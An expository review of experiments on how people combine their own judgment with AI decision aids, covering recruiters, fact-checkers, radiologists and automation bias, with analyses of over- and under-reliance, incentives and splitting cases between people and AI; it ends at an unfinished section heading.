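Accuracy rises as the aid improves, but so does the accuracy the user loses by relying on a fixed assumption about how reliable aids are. On the hard task, the loss grows from 1.3 points with the 60% aid to 7.1 with the 96% aid. On the easier task, it grows from 0.5 to 5.2 points. This fixed assumption is enough to reproduce the main findings, including the lack of any real benefit from the 60% aid. The findings are also consistent with participants adjusting their trust somewhat, but too little.

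### Does it help to know how reliable the aid is?

If people undervalue good aids, the obvious remedy is to tell them how reliable the aids are. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber (2020) had 36 people look for financial fraud, first unaided and then with an aid that highlighted important sources of information. They randomly divided the participants into four groups, told three that the aid was 100%, 90% and 80% reliable respectively, and gave the fourth no figure.

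Only the people who believed the aid was perfect followed it systematically. Their median score rose to 100%, and they took half as long and looked at half as many sources. In the other groups, the aid hardly affected where people looked, and the person and aid together were right less often than the aid alone. People who knew that the aid was wrong in one case out of ten trusted their own judgment over its suggestions, although their judgment was considerably worse.

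Treating 100% differently from 90% makes some sense, because users of a perfect aid don't have to check anything, while users of a 90% aid have to find the wrong suggestions or accept them. These participants evidently couldn't find them well enough to justify trying. However, with an average of nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between the groups that were told 90%, 80% or nothing. Everyone also worked unaided first, so practice may account for part of the improvement in the 100% group.

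Users can also learn an aid's reliability from experience. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked 36 students to judge whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. Each aid appeared as its own avatar above the shape and suggested an answer. One aid was right 82% of the time and the other 50%, no better than guessing. When students used one aid for a whole session, with feedback after each answer, the aids helped more on hard shapes, and the 50% aid made students slower than they were alone. In a second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order. Reliability then affected performance less, and it mattered more whether the suggestion on that particular trial was right.

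Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were right less than half the time on hard shapes when the better aid gave a wrong answer, because they judged that these students were not engaging with the task. Excluding them could hide over-reliance on the aid. Some of them may also have been using the aid correctly, since the formula above implies that an ideal user whose unaided accuracy is below about 81% should usually follow an 82% reliable aid, even when it is wrong.

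*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of disclosure. Its 89 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, marked the direction they thought it was drifting and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence and gave a final answer, which counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the truth. Each person worked with seven advisers, whose behavior the researchers set relative to that person's. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and another was 20 points less accurate. Others were more or less confident, or had confidence that was a better or worse guide to whether they were right. A Bayesian program calculated the best possible final answer on each trial from the information the participant had.

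In the first experiment, participants had to learn about the advisers from feedback. Advice raised their average accuracy from 42% to 51%. Participants gained the most, 16 points, with the more accurate adviser, but they also fell furthest short with it, finishing 12 points below the program and 6 points below the adviser. Even the poor adviser did not lower average accuracy.

In the second experiment, a screen before each set of trials showed the accuracy and confidence of both the participant and the adviser. With the more accurate adviser, the gain was 17 points and the gap was 10. Across all advisers, showing this information did not reliably bring participants' use of advice closer to the ideal. On average, participants moved about 35% of the way from their own answer toward the adviser's. The ideal was about 50%, because the advisers were as accurate overall as the participants. Participants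 also gave too much weight to advisers who sounded confident in general, and too little to an adviser's unusually high confidence on a particular trial.

Zonca and colleagues conclude that people knew roughly how good the adviser was but failed to apply that knowledge to each decision. This is evidence against training that only teaches users an aid's accuracy. It doesn't rule out other kinds of training, because participants were taught how to read the figures but not how to act on them.

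### Do less competent people lose more?

The same study found that participants who were less accurate on their own were also more overconfident, and their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Both traits were associated with poorer use of advice. Zonca and colleagues suggest that less able people may therefore carry a "triple burden" of making more mistakes, being worse at recognizing them, and benefiting less from advice that could correct them.

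The differences between people were large. The third of participants who used advice worst gained 0 to 2 points of accuracy from most advisers and lost 4 with the inaccurate one. The third who used it best gained 13 points on average, and 7 even from the inaccurate adviser. But these groups reflect how well people used advice, not how competent they were at the task, so they don't directly measure the effect of incompetence. The links between accuracy, self-knowledge and advice use are also correlations. Self-knowledge predicted good use of advice even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, which suggests that skill at the task wasn't the whole explanation.

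Whether less competent people lose more also depends on whether the loss is measured against what they could achieve with the aid or against how well they do alone. Because Zonca and colleagues tailored the advisers, a weak participant's best adviser was only 20 points better than that participant. In most workplaces, everybody uses the same aid, and the weakest have the most to gain from it. The two tasks in the fixed-trust table can also represent two people with different levels of skill at the same task. With the 96% aid, the weaker person gains almost 20 points over working alone and the stronger about 7, but the weaker person also wastes more of what the aid could provide, 7.1 points against 5.2.

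### Two baselines and opposite conclusions

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could average results from different tasks.

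Across 370 comparisons, people with AI did better than people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by an average of 0.23. An organization that must keep a human in charge, for legal or safety reasons, should care mostly about the first average. One that is free to automate the decision, or to do without the AI, also needs the second.

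An AI aid can improve people's decisions and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Their meta-analysis found the same pattern overall. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations below the AI, even though these were the cases in which people gained most over working alone.

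Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They may be right, but the pattern can arise without any difference in that skill. In the fixed-trust calculation, the user who scores 84.1% alone would reach about 87% with an aid that is right 75% of the time, which is better than either would do alone. With the 96% aid, the same user with the same habits scores 91.5%, which is worse than the aid alone.

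The meta-analysis could not isolate the effect of a better aid because its experiments differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues came closer by varying reliability within a single task. Zonca and colleagues added the ideal as a third baseline. With the more accurate adviser, their program beat the adviser by about 6 points, so participants had something to contribute, and handing over the decision would also have wasted information. In the meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, much as the ratings made none in the laboratory color task.

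### From students to trained operators

Most participants in these detection and advice experiments were students or other young adults whose only stake in the task was a small payment. The color-sorting sessions lasted 45 minutes, and Zonca's participants completed only 54 trials with each adviser. Someone who has worked with the same aid for years might trust it very differently.

Still, lack of practice with the aid does not fully explain the shortfall. It remained even though the color sorters had 50 practice trials with their aid and Zonca's participants tended to settle into a stable way of using each adviser within about 18 trials. Learning is also easier in some respects in the laboratory than in a workplace. Participants learned the right answer after every trial, whereas a baggage screener may never find out about a missed weapon.

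The ideal score is harder to define outside the laboratory. In the color task, the aid's errors were independent of the participant's by design, so agreement between them was strong evidence. When a person and an aid share evidence, they may make the same mistakes, which lowers the best score they could reach together. Dangerous cases are also rare in most real detection work, and missing one is usually worse than a false alarm. An operator who often checks an aid's all-clear may therefore be acting sensibly, even if doing so would look inefficient in an experiment with equal numbers of blue and orange samples.

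Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, who included doctors, students and online workers. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because the doctors and online workers mostly did different tasks with different AI systems, and results varied enormously between experiments. Going by the fixed-trust table, a trained operator with a higher d′ should lose less of a good aid's benefit than a novice with the same habits, but losing even 5 correct decisions in every 100 would be serious in an airport or a clinic.

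## Recruiters and fact-checkers who work less when the aid is better

In the detection experiments, people made poor use of good aids, but better aids still tended to raise their accuracy. The fixed-trust calculation held people's own skill constant across aids. If a better aid leads people to look less carefully, accuracy can fall.

### How less checking can cancel out a better aid

Suppose an aid is right in 75% of cases, and its user catches 60% of its errors and never overrides correct advice. In 100 cases, the aid makes 25 errors, the user corrects 15, and 90 decisions end up right. Now suppose a better aid is right in 85% of cases, but the user relaxes and catches only 20% of its errors. The user corrects 3 of the 15 errors, and 88 decisions end up right. If the user had still caught 60% of the errors, 94 decisions would have been right.

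If the aid errs with probability p and the user catches a share q of its errors, accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses this formula to study how to pay people who check an AI's work. A small lapse in attention is not enough to make the better aid harmful, because accuracy with the 85% aid falls below 90% only if the user catches fewer than a third of its errors.

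A user who checks less when the aid is better may be acting sensibly. Catching 60% of errors instead of 20% corrects 10 more decisions in 100 with the weaker aid, but only 6 more with the stronger one. Someone who thinks the extra work is worthwhile only if it corrects at least 8 more will check the weaker aid carefully and the stronger one hardly at all. This doesn't contradict Good's proof that free information never hurts, because the user saves effort worth 8 correct decisions and ends up with only 2 more wrong ones. The employer is worse off, because it cares about accuracy and doesn't share in the saved effort.

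Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, builds a mathematical model on the same idea. In the model, the user investigates a case only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt, and investigating always reveals the right answer. Decisions are therefore perfect when the AI is either useless or perfect, and worse when it is anything in between. Real investigation is much less reliable, so Dell'Acqua tested the idea on professional recruiters.

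### 181 recruiters, 44 applications each

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience to decide which applicants to interview for a software engineering job, judging them only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a math test, so every decision had a right answer. The recruiters charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn up to $20 more for accuracy.

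He randomly assigned them to work with no AI or with one of three AIs. One always gave the right answer. The other two used algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, and were right about 85% and 75% of the time. The instructions gave recruiters these percentages and described the 85% AI as having performed "very well", with "a few mistakes" on close calls, and the 75% AI as having performed "well", with "some mistakes".

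All recruiters judged the first four applications without AI. Those with an AI used it for the next eight. After each of these 12 decisions, all recruiters learned whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 applications, on which they got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI version (Dell'Acqua) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score, 1 to 10 | Time per application |
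|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 s |
| 75% reliable | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 s |
| 85% reliable | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 s |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 s |

The confidence-weighted score runs from 1, for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence, to 10, for a right decision made with extreme confidence. Hesitant decisions score in the middle.

Neither imperfect AI lowered accuracy compared with no AI. The paper is well known for the fall in performance from the 75% AI to the 85% AI, and the size of that fall depends on the measure. The share of correct decisions was one percentage point lower with the better AI, a gap that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.5). The data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for the better AI to a 4-point disadvantage. The confidence-weighted score was 0.21 points lower with the better AI, with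 a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis adjusts for.

Extra correct decisions can account for less than half of that 0.21. Changing a decision from wrong to right adds at most 9 points, and the groups differed by about one decision in 100, which contributes at most 0.09. The rest must come from recruiters with the 75% AI being surer when they were right, less sure when they were wrong, or both. This may matter to a firm that ranks applicants by recruiters' confidence, but it is weak evidence that the better AI led to worse choices about whom to interview.

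The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The 75% group was therefore the unusual one, because it took longer than everybody else. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they clicked to reveal parts of an application, so the 75% group seems to have spent the extra time thinking about the same facts.

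The "asleep at the wheel" description also fits the 85% group poorly. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 85%, but these recruiters scored 74% and overrode about 26 recommendations in 100. To score 11 points below the AI, they must have overridden about 18 correct recommendations and about 8 wrong ones. Most of their lost accuracy therefore came from under-reliance, which the effort example omits because it assumes that users never override correct advice. The same arithmetic implies that recruiters with the 75% AI overrode 24 of its 25 wrong recommendations and 23 correct ones. People who were right 72% of the time alone are unlikely to have caught nearly every error, so the published averages may not be exactly consistent.

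### Did experience change the result?

Dell'Acqua also compared recruiters who said they had considerable recruiting experience, 72% of the sample, with the rest. Among the experienced recruiters, the 75% AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 points over no AI, and the 85% AI raised it by 1.0. Among the others, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. The better AI therefore helped less than the worse one only among experienced recruiters, and Dell'Acqua attributes the overall result to them.

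The AI that was always right raised accuracy by 10.9 points for experienced recruiters and 16.8 for the rest. Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced recruiters rely more on their own judgment, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is always right. This is plausible, but recruiters rated their own experience, the standard errors of these estimates are about 2 to 4 points, and the paper reports no test of whether the two groups differ.

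Recruiters with the 75% AI had an advantage of 3.3 points over recruiters without AI in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 points in the second. The advantage did not grow, although according to the abstract these recruiters learned to work better with the AI.

### Collins's objections

Collins (2024), in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the share of correct decisions was about the same with the 75% AI, the 85% AI and no AI. He concludes that, because the 85% AI would have done much better without the recruiters, firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive, which is nearly the opposite of Dell'Acqua's conclusion.

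Collins's second objection is that the two groups read different descriptions of the AI as well as different percentages. The descriptions differed in how well the AI had performed, how pleased the company was and how many mistakes there had been. Any of these differences could have changed how hard recruiters worked, and Collins suspects that the words mattered more than the numbers. If so, a firm could get recruiters to work harder by keeping the 85% AI and describing it less favourably. He expected a replication to find the same differences in time and effort, but not in accuracy. Nobody appears to have published a replication that separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the AI's reliability.

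Popular accounts have nevertheless made the result sound stronger than it is. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong on both measures of accuracy. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is true only of the time recruiters spent.

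### Fact-checking with an AI's probabilities

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which measured how both effort and accuracy change with an AI's confidence. Members of the US public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that was higher the more accurate they were.

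The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Participants saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so that about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true. Participants answered questions to check that they understood this, practiced on five statements, and received the right answer after every judgment.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave a probability of 50%. They also clicked the search link and used outside sources less often. They were still more accurate when the AI's estimate was confident, because the information in the estimate raised accuracy by more than the reduced effort lowered it. They were right about 64% of the time when the AI showed a probability of 57%,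 and 79% when it showed 81%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that showing people the AI's probability would always do at least as well as blurring or hiding it, whereas Dell'Acqua suggested that a less precise AI can lead to better decisions. The experiments differ in too many ways to explain the disagreement, but the fact-checking result is based on about 45,000 judgments in its first stage alone, compared with 5,184 from the recruiters.

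### Too sure of their own research

People still made poor use of the AI's confident estimates. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. Overall, people and the AI together reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with the 73.3% the AI would have reached alone.

Participants' reduced effort explains little of this. Across all statements, displaying the AI's estimate made participants' own evidence only 0.1 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer. The drop was 2.7 points for statements that the AI gave a probability below 25%, but these were rare.

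The larger problem was how participants combined the evidence. Someone who ignores good advice may undervalue the advice or overvalue their own judgment, and the final answer alone doesn't reveal which. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated how informative participants' own research was from the judgments they made without seeing the AI's prediction. They then inferred how much weight participants gave to that research and to the AI when they had both. In a simple version of the model, where 1 is the correct weight, participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6.

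The weights are exponents on the odds. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, a participant's research puts the odds at 5 to 2 in favor of true, and the AI puts them at 4 to 1 against. Multiplying the odds gives 5 to 8, or a 38% chance that the statement is true, so the best answer is "false". With the weights that participants used, the chance is 59% and they answer "true". Correcting only the weight on the AI lowers it to 52%, so they still answer "true", while correcting only the weight on their own research lowers it to 45%, so they answer "false".

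The same was true on average. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add 0.1. Weighing the evidence perfectly would add 2.2. The raw answers also point to overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. The division between overconfidence and distrust is less certain, because the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance and assumed that everyone combines evidence in the same way. Some of the same researchers found the reverse among radiologists, who judged their own evidence roughly correctly but distrusted the AI.

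### Dividing the cases between people and the AI

If people are worse than the AI on some cases and better on others, an organization can split the work. Agarwal and colleagues propose comparing the AI's accuracy with the accuracy of people who see x, the probability the AI gives that a statement is true. For a calibrated AI, accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. When the AI gives 50%, it is right half the time and people are right 62% of the time, so a person should decide. When it gives 90%, it is right 90% of the time and people do worse, so the AI should decide. The cutoffs were 33% and 69%, with people deciding the cases in between.

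In September 2024, the researchers tested this rule and four alternatives on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each.

| Arrangement (Agarwal and colleagues) | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 s |
| People decide and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 s |
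| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 s |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its probability for each case | 74.7% | 16 s |

Splitting the cases between people and the AI raised accuracy by 2.6 points over showing people the AI's estimate every time, and it more than halved the human work. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Nearly all the benefit came from deciding whether a person or the AI should handle each case. Showing people the AI's estimate for the cases they kept made no reliable difference, because an estimate near 50% gives them little information.

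As AI improves, people have less to add. The researchers repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to web search. Alone, it was right 86.4% of the time. If people decided every case and responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right 83.0% of the time, far more often than with GPT-4o but less often than the new model alone. The best split of cases between people and the model would give people 13.9% and reach 86.7% accuracy. These predictions are based on how people behaved in 2024, and people who know they are using a far better model may check its estimates even less.

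### Would training restore the effort?

Neither experiment varied training, so neither shows its effect. Both gave participants some practice with feedback on the AI they would use, and told them how reliable it was or what its probabilities meant. More training might still correct the fact-checkers' overconfidence. But even if it taught them to weigh evidence perfectly, the estimated gain of 2.2 points would be no larger than that from splitting the cases, which required no training.

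Training seems less promising as a remedy for low effort. A recruiter who learns that an AI is right 99% of the time has a good reason not to check it. Training people to find errors more quickly would make checking take less effort, but they would still have to be motivated to check.

Paying for accuracy becomes less effective as the aid improves. Suppose it takes 10 cents' worth of effort per case to catch 60% of the aid's errors instead of 20%. With an aid that is wrong in 25% of cases, the effort produces an extra correct answer one time in 10, so a bonus of $1 per correct answer makes it worthwhile. With an aid that is wrong in 1% of cases, the bonus has to be $25. Yin and colleagues prove that if payment depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort always grows without limit as the aid's errors become rarer.

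Yin and colleagues propose planting cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and paying a bonus to people who correct it. If 5% of cases are planted, a bonus of $5 per corrected error is enough to justify the same 10 cents of effort, however good the aid is. The scheme costs the employer about 15 cents per case. They support it with proofs and simulations but have not tested it on people.

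Bonuses have had modest results in trials with real people. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, paid 180 people to identify distorted photographs with an AI's help. Offering a bonus for any photograph people solved themselves cut the share of AI answers they accepted outright from 51% to 13%. But many took the bonus and then entered the AI's answer anyway, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2%. A bonus offered only when the AI's confidence was low raised accuracy to 65.3%, and by 7.5 percentage points on photographs where people tend to beat the AI. Holstein and colleagues report these differences in accuracy as highly significant, but the differences are tiny compared with the variation between people, and groups of 60 would not normally be large enough to detect them. People offered this targeted bonus also completed fewer photographs in the time allowed,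 so they got fewer right in total. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for accuracy neither raised human raters' accuracy significantly nor reduced their over-reliance on the AI.

Splitting the cases has better support than bonuses or training, but it requires that the AI's confidence be a good guide to its accuracy and that the organization be allowed to let the AI decide alone. An employer that must have a person review every application can still benefit from knowing where the AI tends to fail. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends AI with predictable weak spots so that reviewers can save their effort for the cases that need it.

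## Clinicians who combine their own reading with an AI prediction

The fact-checkers, who were members of the public, overrated their own research. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, 227 radiologists gave their own readings roughly the right weight. But despite years of training in their task, they gave the AI's predictions far too little weight and overlooked how much of the AI's evidence they already had.

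### Chest X-rays with and without an AI

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 194 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and another 33 from a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

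CheXpert, an AI trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, estimated the same probabilities from the X-ray alone, without the patient history. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Every radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the history and some with both, except for a group of 35 who followed a slightly different order.

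Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the judgment of five experienced chest specialists. A condition counted as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with the panel, which could be wrong. The panel also saw the histories, which put the AI at a disadvantage.

The AI separated patients with and without a condition better than 78% of the radiologists did. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would have done better still, so each contained information the other lacked. Yet showing radiologists the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their stated probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Patient history did improve accuracy, reducing the average distance between a radiologist's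 probability and the panel's verdict by 4%.

Reduced effort does not seem to be the reason, since radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Instead, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but less accurate than they were without the AI when its prediction fell in the middle of the range. Seeing an uncertain prediction could not make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been using these predictions wrongly.

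### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition, and a radiologist and an AI both detect the same faint shadow, which is twice as common in patients with the condition as in patients without it. Each estimates the odds of the condition at 2 to 1. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent multiplies the two and gets 4 to 1, or 80%. The correct odds are still 2 to 1, or 67%, because both estimates rely on the same shadow. If the AI had found a separate sign of equal strength, 80% would have been correct.

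Whether the mistake matters depends on the doctor's threshold for treatment. A doctor who treats every patient with a probability above 50% would treat this one either way. But a doctor who requires 75%, perhaps because the treatment is risky, would wrongly treat the patient because of the mistake.

When the AI and the clinician share only some of their information, ignoring the overlap can move the clinician's judgment in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, that prediction is mild evidence for the condition, because it is above the usual rate. But suppose the radiologist has already seen a large shadow on this patient's scan, and the AI usually gives about 70% when such a shadow is a genuine sign of disease. The 30% is then surprisingly low and should make the radiologist less confident that the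 patient has the condition, but a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will become more confident.

### How the researchers inferred the radiologists' reasoning

To detect this, Agarwal and colleagues needed the same radiologist to read the same X-ray with and without the AI. The radiologists in Vietnam each read 60 patients' X-rays four times, once with each combination of information, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The group of 35 read 50 X-rays first without the AI and then with it.

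The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's predictions and a radiologist's unaided probabilities. Its output approximates what someone reasoning correctly would conclude from both, allowing for the overlap between them. The researchers then looked for the rule that best reproduced the probabilities radiologists gave when they could see the AI's predictions. As in the fact-checking analysis, the rule's weights are exponents on the odds, and a weight of 1 is correct.

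The rule that best fit the radiologists' answers did not adjust for the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own reading, and gave them weights of 0.26 and 0.88. At that weight, an AI prediction that would quadruple the odds if it were independent of the radiologist's reading raises them by only 43%. Two rules that adjusted for the overlap fit much worse.

Underweighting the AI could not alone have caused the losses, because someone who only underreacts to evidence still moves in the right direction and does no worse than without it. Movement in the wrong direction is the sign of correlation neglect. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates, although a correct reasoner would on average have lowered them.

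Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what correlation neglect would do to them.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The error is the distance between the stated probability and the panel's verdict, and it averaged 0.22 across the experiment. Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero, which matches the overall result. The sizes of the individual changes are less certain, because the sorting relies on each radiologist's unaided reading. If that reading was extreme partly by chance, the radiologist will tend to give a less extreme answer when reading the same scan again, with or without an AI. Sorting by the AI's prediction,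 as in the previous comparison, avoids this problem.

The researchers did not plan the analysis of weights in advance, and they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly about probabilities or misunderstood how the AI worked. Training on CheXpert might fix the second problem but not the first.

Until someone corrects these errors, Agarwal and colleagues recommend splitting the cases between radiologists and the AI. In the best division they calculated for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, radiologists would decide up to 51% of cases if a missed diagnosis is very serious, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Uncertain AI estimates made the radiologists' decisions worse, whereas they made no reliable difference to the fact-checkers.

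### When overlap makes an AI harmful

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), sets out when this kind of harm should occur. It models evidence as a set of equally informative cues. A person has some of them and the AI has some, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The model describes the person's behavior by how far they allow for the overlap and by their trust, which is the weight they give the AI compared with what a correct reasoner would give it.

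Take a reader who has nine cues and is right 84.1% of the time alone, and an AI with three cues that is right 71.8% of the time. If the reader ignores any overlap, the model's formula gives these results:

| Weight given to the AI | AI's three cues are all among the reader's nine | AI's three cues are all new |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Half | 83.7% | 86.9% |
| Full | 82.7% | 87.6% |

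In the middle column, the AI adds no new information, and a reader who trusts it counts three of the nine cues twice. The reader does best to ignore the AI, and partial distrust limits the damage. In the right-hand column, the same distrust wastes useful evidence. So no single level of trust is correct for people who neglect overlap, and a course that taught everyone to trust an accurate AI more would help some users and harm others.

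Kong and colleagues prove that an AI can make such a person less accurate than they would be alone only if the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's cues that are redundant, is greater than 1 minus half the person's trust. The overlap must therefore be more than half with full trust and more than three-quarters with half trust. The AI must also be fairly weak compared with the person.

Within that range, a better AI can do more harm. An AI that uses one of the reader's nine cues would lower accuracy from 84.1% to 83.2%, and one that uses three would lower it to 82.7%. Accuracy then rises again, returning to 84.1% when the AI uses all nine. In that case the reader counts every cue twice, which makes them overconfident but doesn't change their answers.

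The losses in this example are small. In the model, someone who gives the AI full weight, but no more, loses at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. Correlation neglect distorts probabilities more than it changes answers. But the main version of the model assumes that both answers are equally common and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Neither is usually true in medicine, so the distorted probabilities could affect more decisions there.

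### The 2.6-point gain

Kong and colleagues applied the model to existing data from an experiment on multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. Online workers answered each question alone, then again after seeing an answer from one of two 2024 AI models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

The workers gave the AI only about 28% of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the AI could harm them only if about 86% of its evidence overlapped with theirs, but the estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The data therefore contain no example of the harm the model predicts. The data also show that workers didn't completely ignore the overlap, but not how well they allowed for it.

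With GPT-4o, workers were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the AI alone. To estimate how much accuracy the workers lost by distrusting the AI, the researchers wrote a rule to settle each disagreement between a worker's first answer and the AI's. It chose whichever was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and how often the AI answered that question correctly in repeated runs. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, while workers had chosen it in 70%. Using the rule raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%.

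The 2.6-point gain in joint performance that the news site Infobae attributed to adjusting trust came from a simulation in which a rule replaced workers' final choices, and nobody's trust changed. The rule also used data on how often the AI got each question right, which a user facing a new question would not have. Accepting every GPT-4o answer would have raised accuracy more, by 3.3 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that this was because the workers could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

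The figure therefore doesn't show what trust training would achieve for clinicians or anyone else. Overlap may also be much greater in radiology, where the person and the AI look at the same image. Even in this experiment, it ranged from about 20% in math to almost zero in moral reasoning. The MIT group plans to study radiology next.

### Does experience protect doctors from wrong advice?

The radiologists were experts, and the MIT data came from online workers, so neither result shows how medical experience changes a doctor's response to an AI. Other researchers have compared experienced and inexperienced doctors, often using a fake AI so they could control when it was wrong.

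The best-known example is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. The first 10 suggested ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience (Dratsch) | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
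|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the advice was wrong and almost none when it was right. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after wrong advice. The experiment does not show how many of these errors the advice caused, because the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram and never rated the same scans without one. The opening run of correct suggestions may also have led them to trust the AI too much. A wrong rating on this scale does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

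In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak spots that bulge from an artery, in brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. With only 30 readings per group, made by very few people, these results are weak evidence that experience protects readers completely.

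### Ear infections

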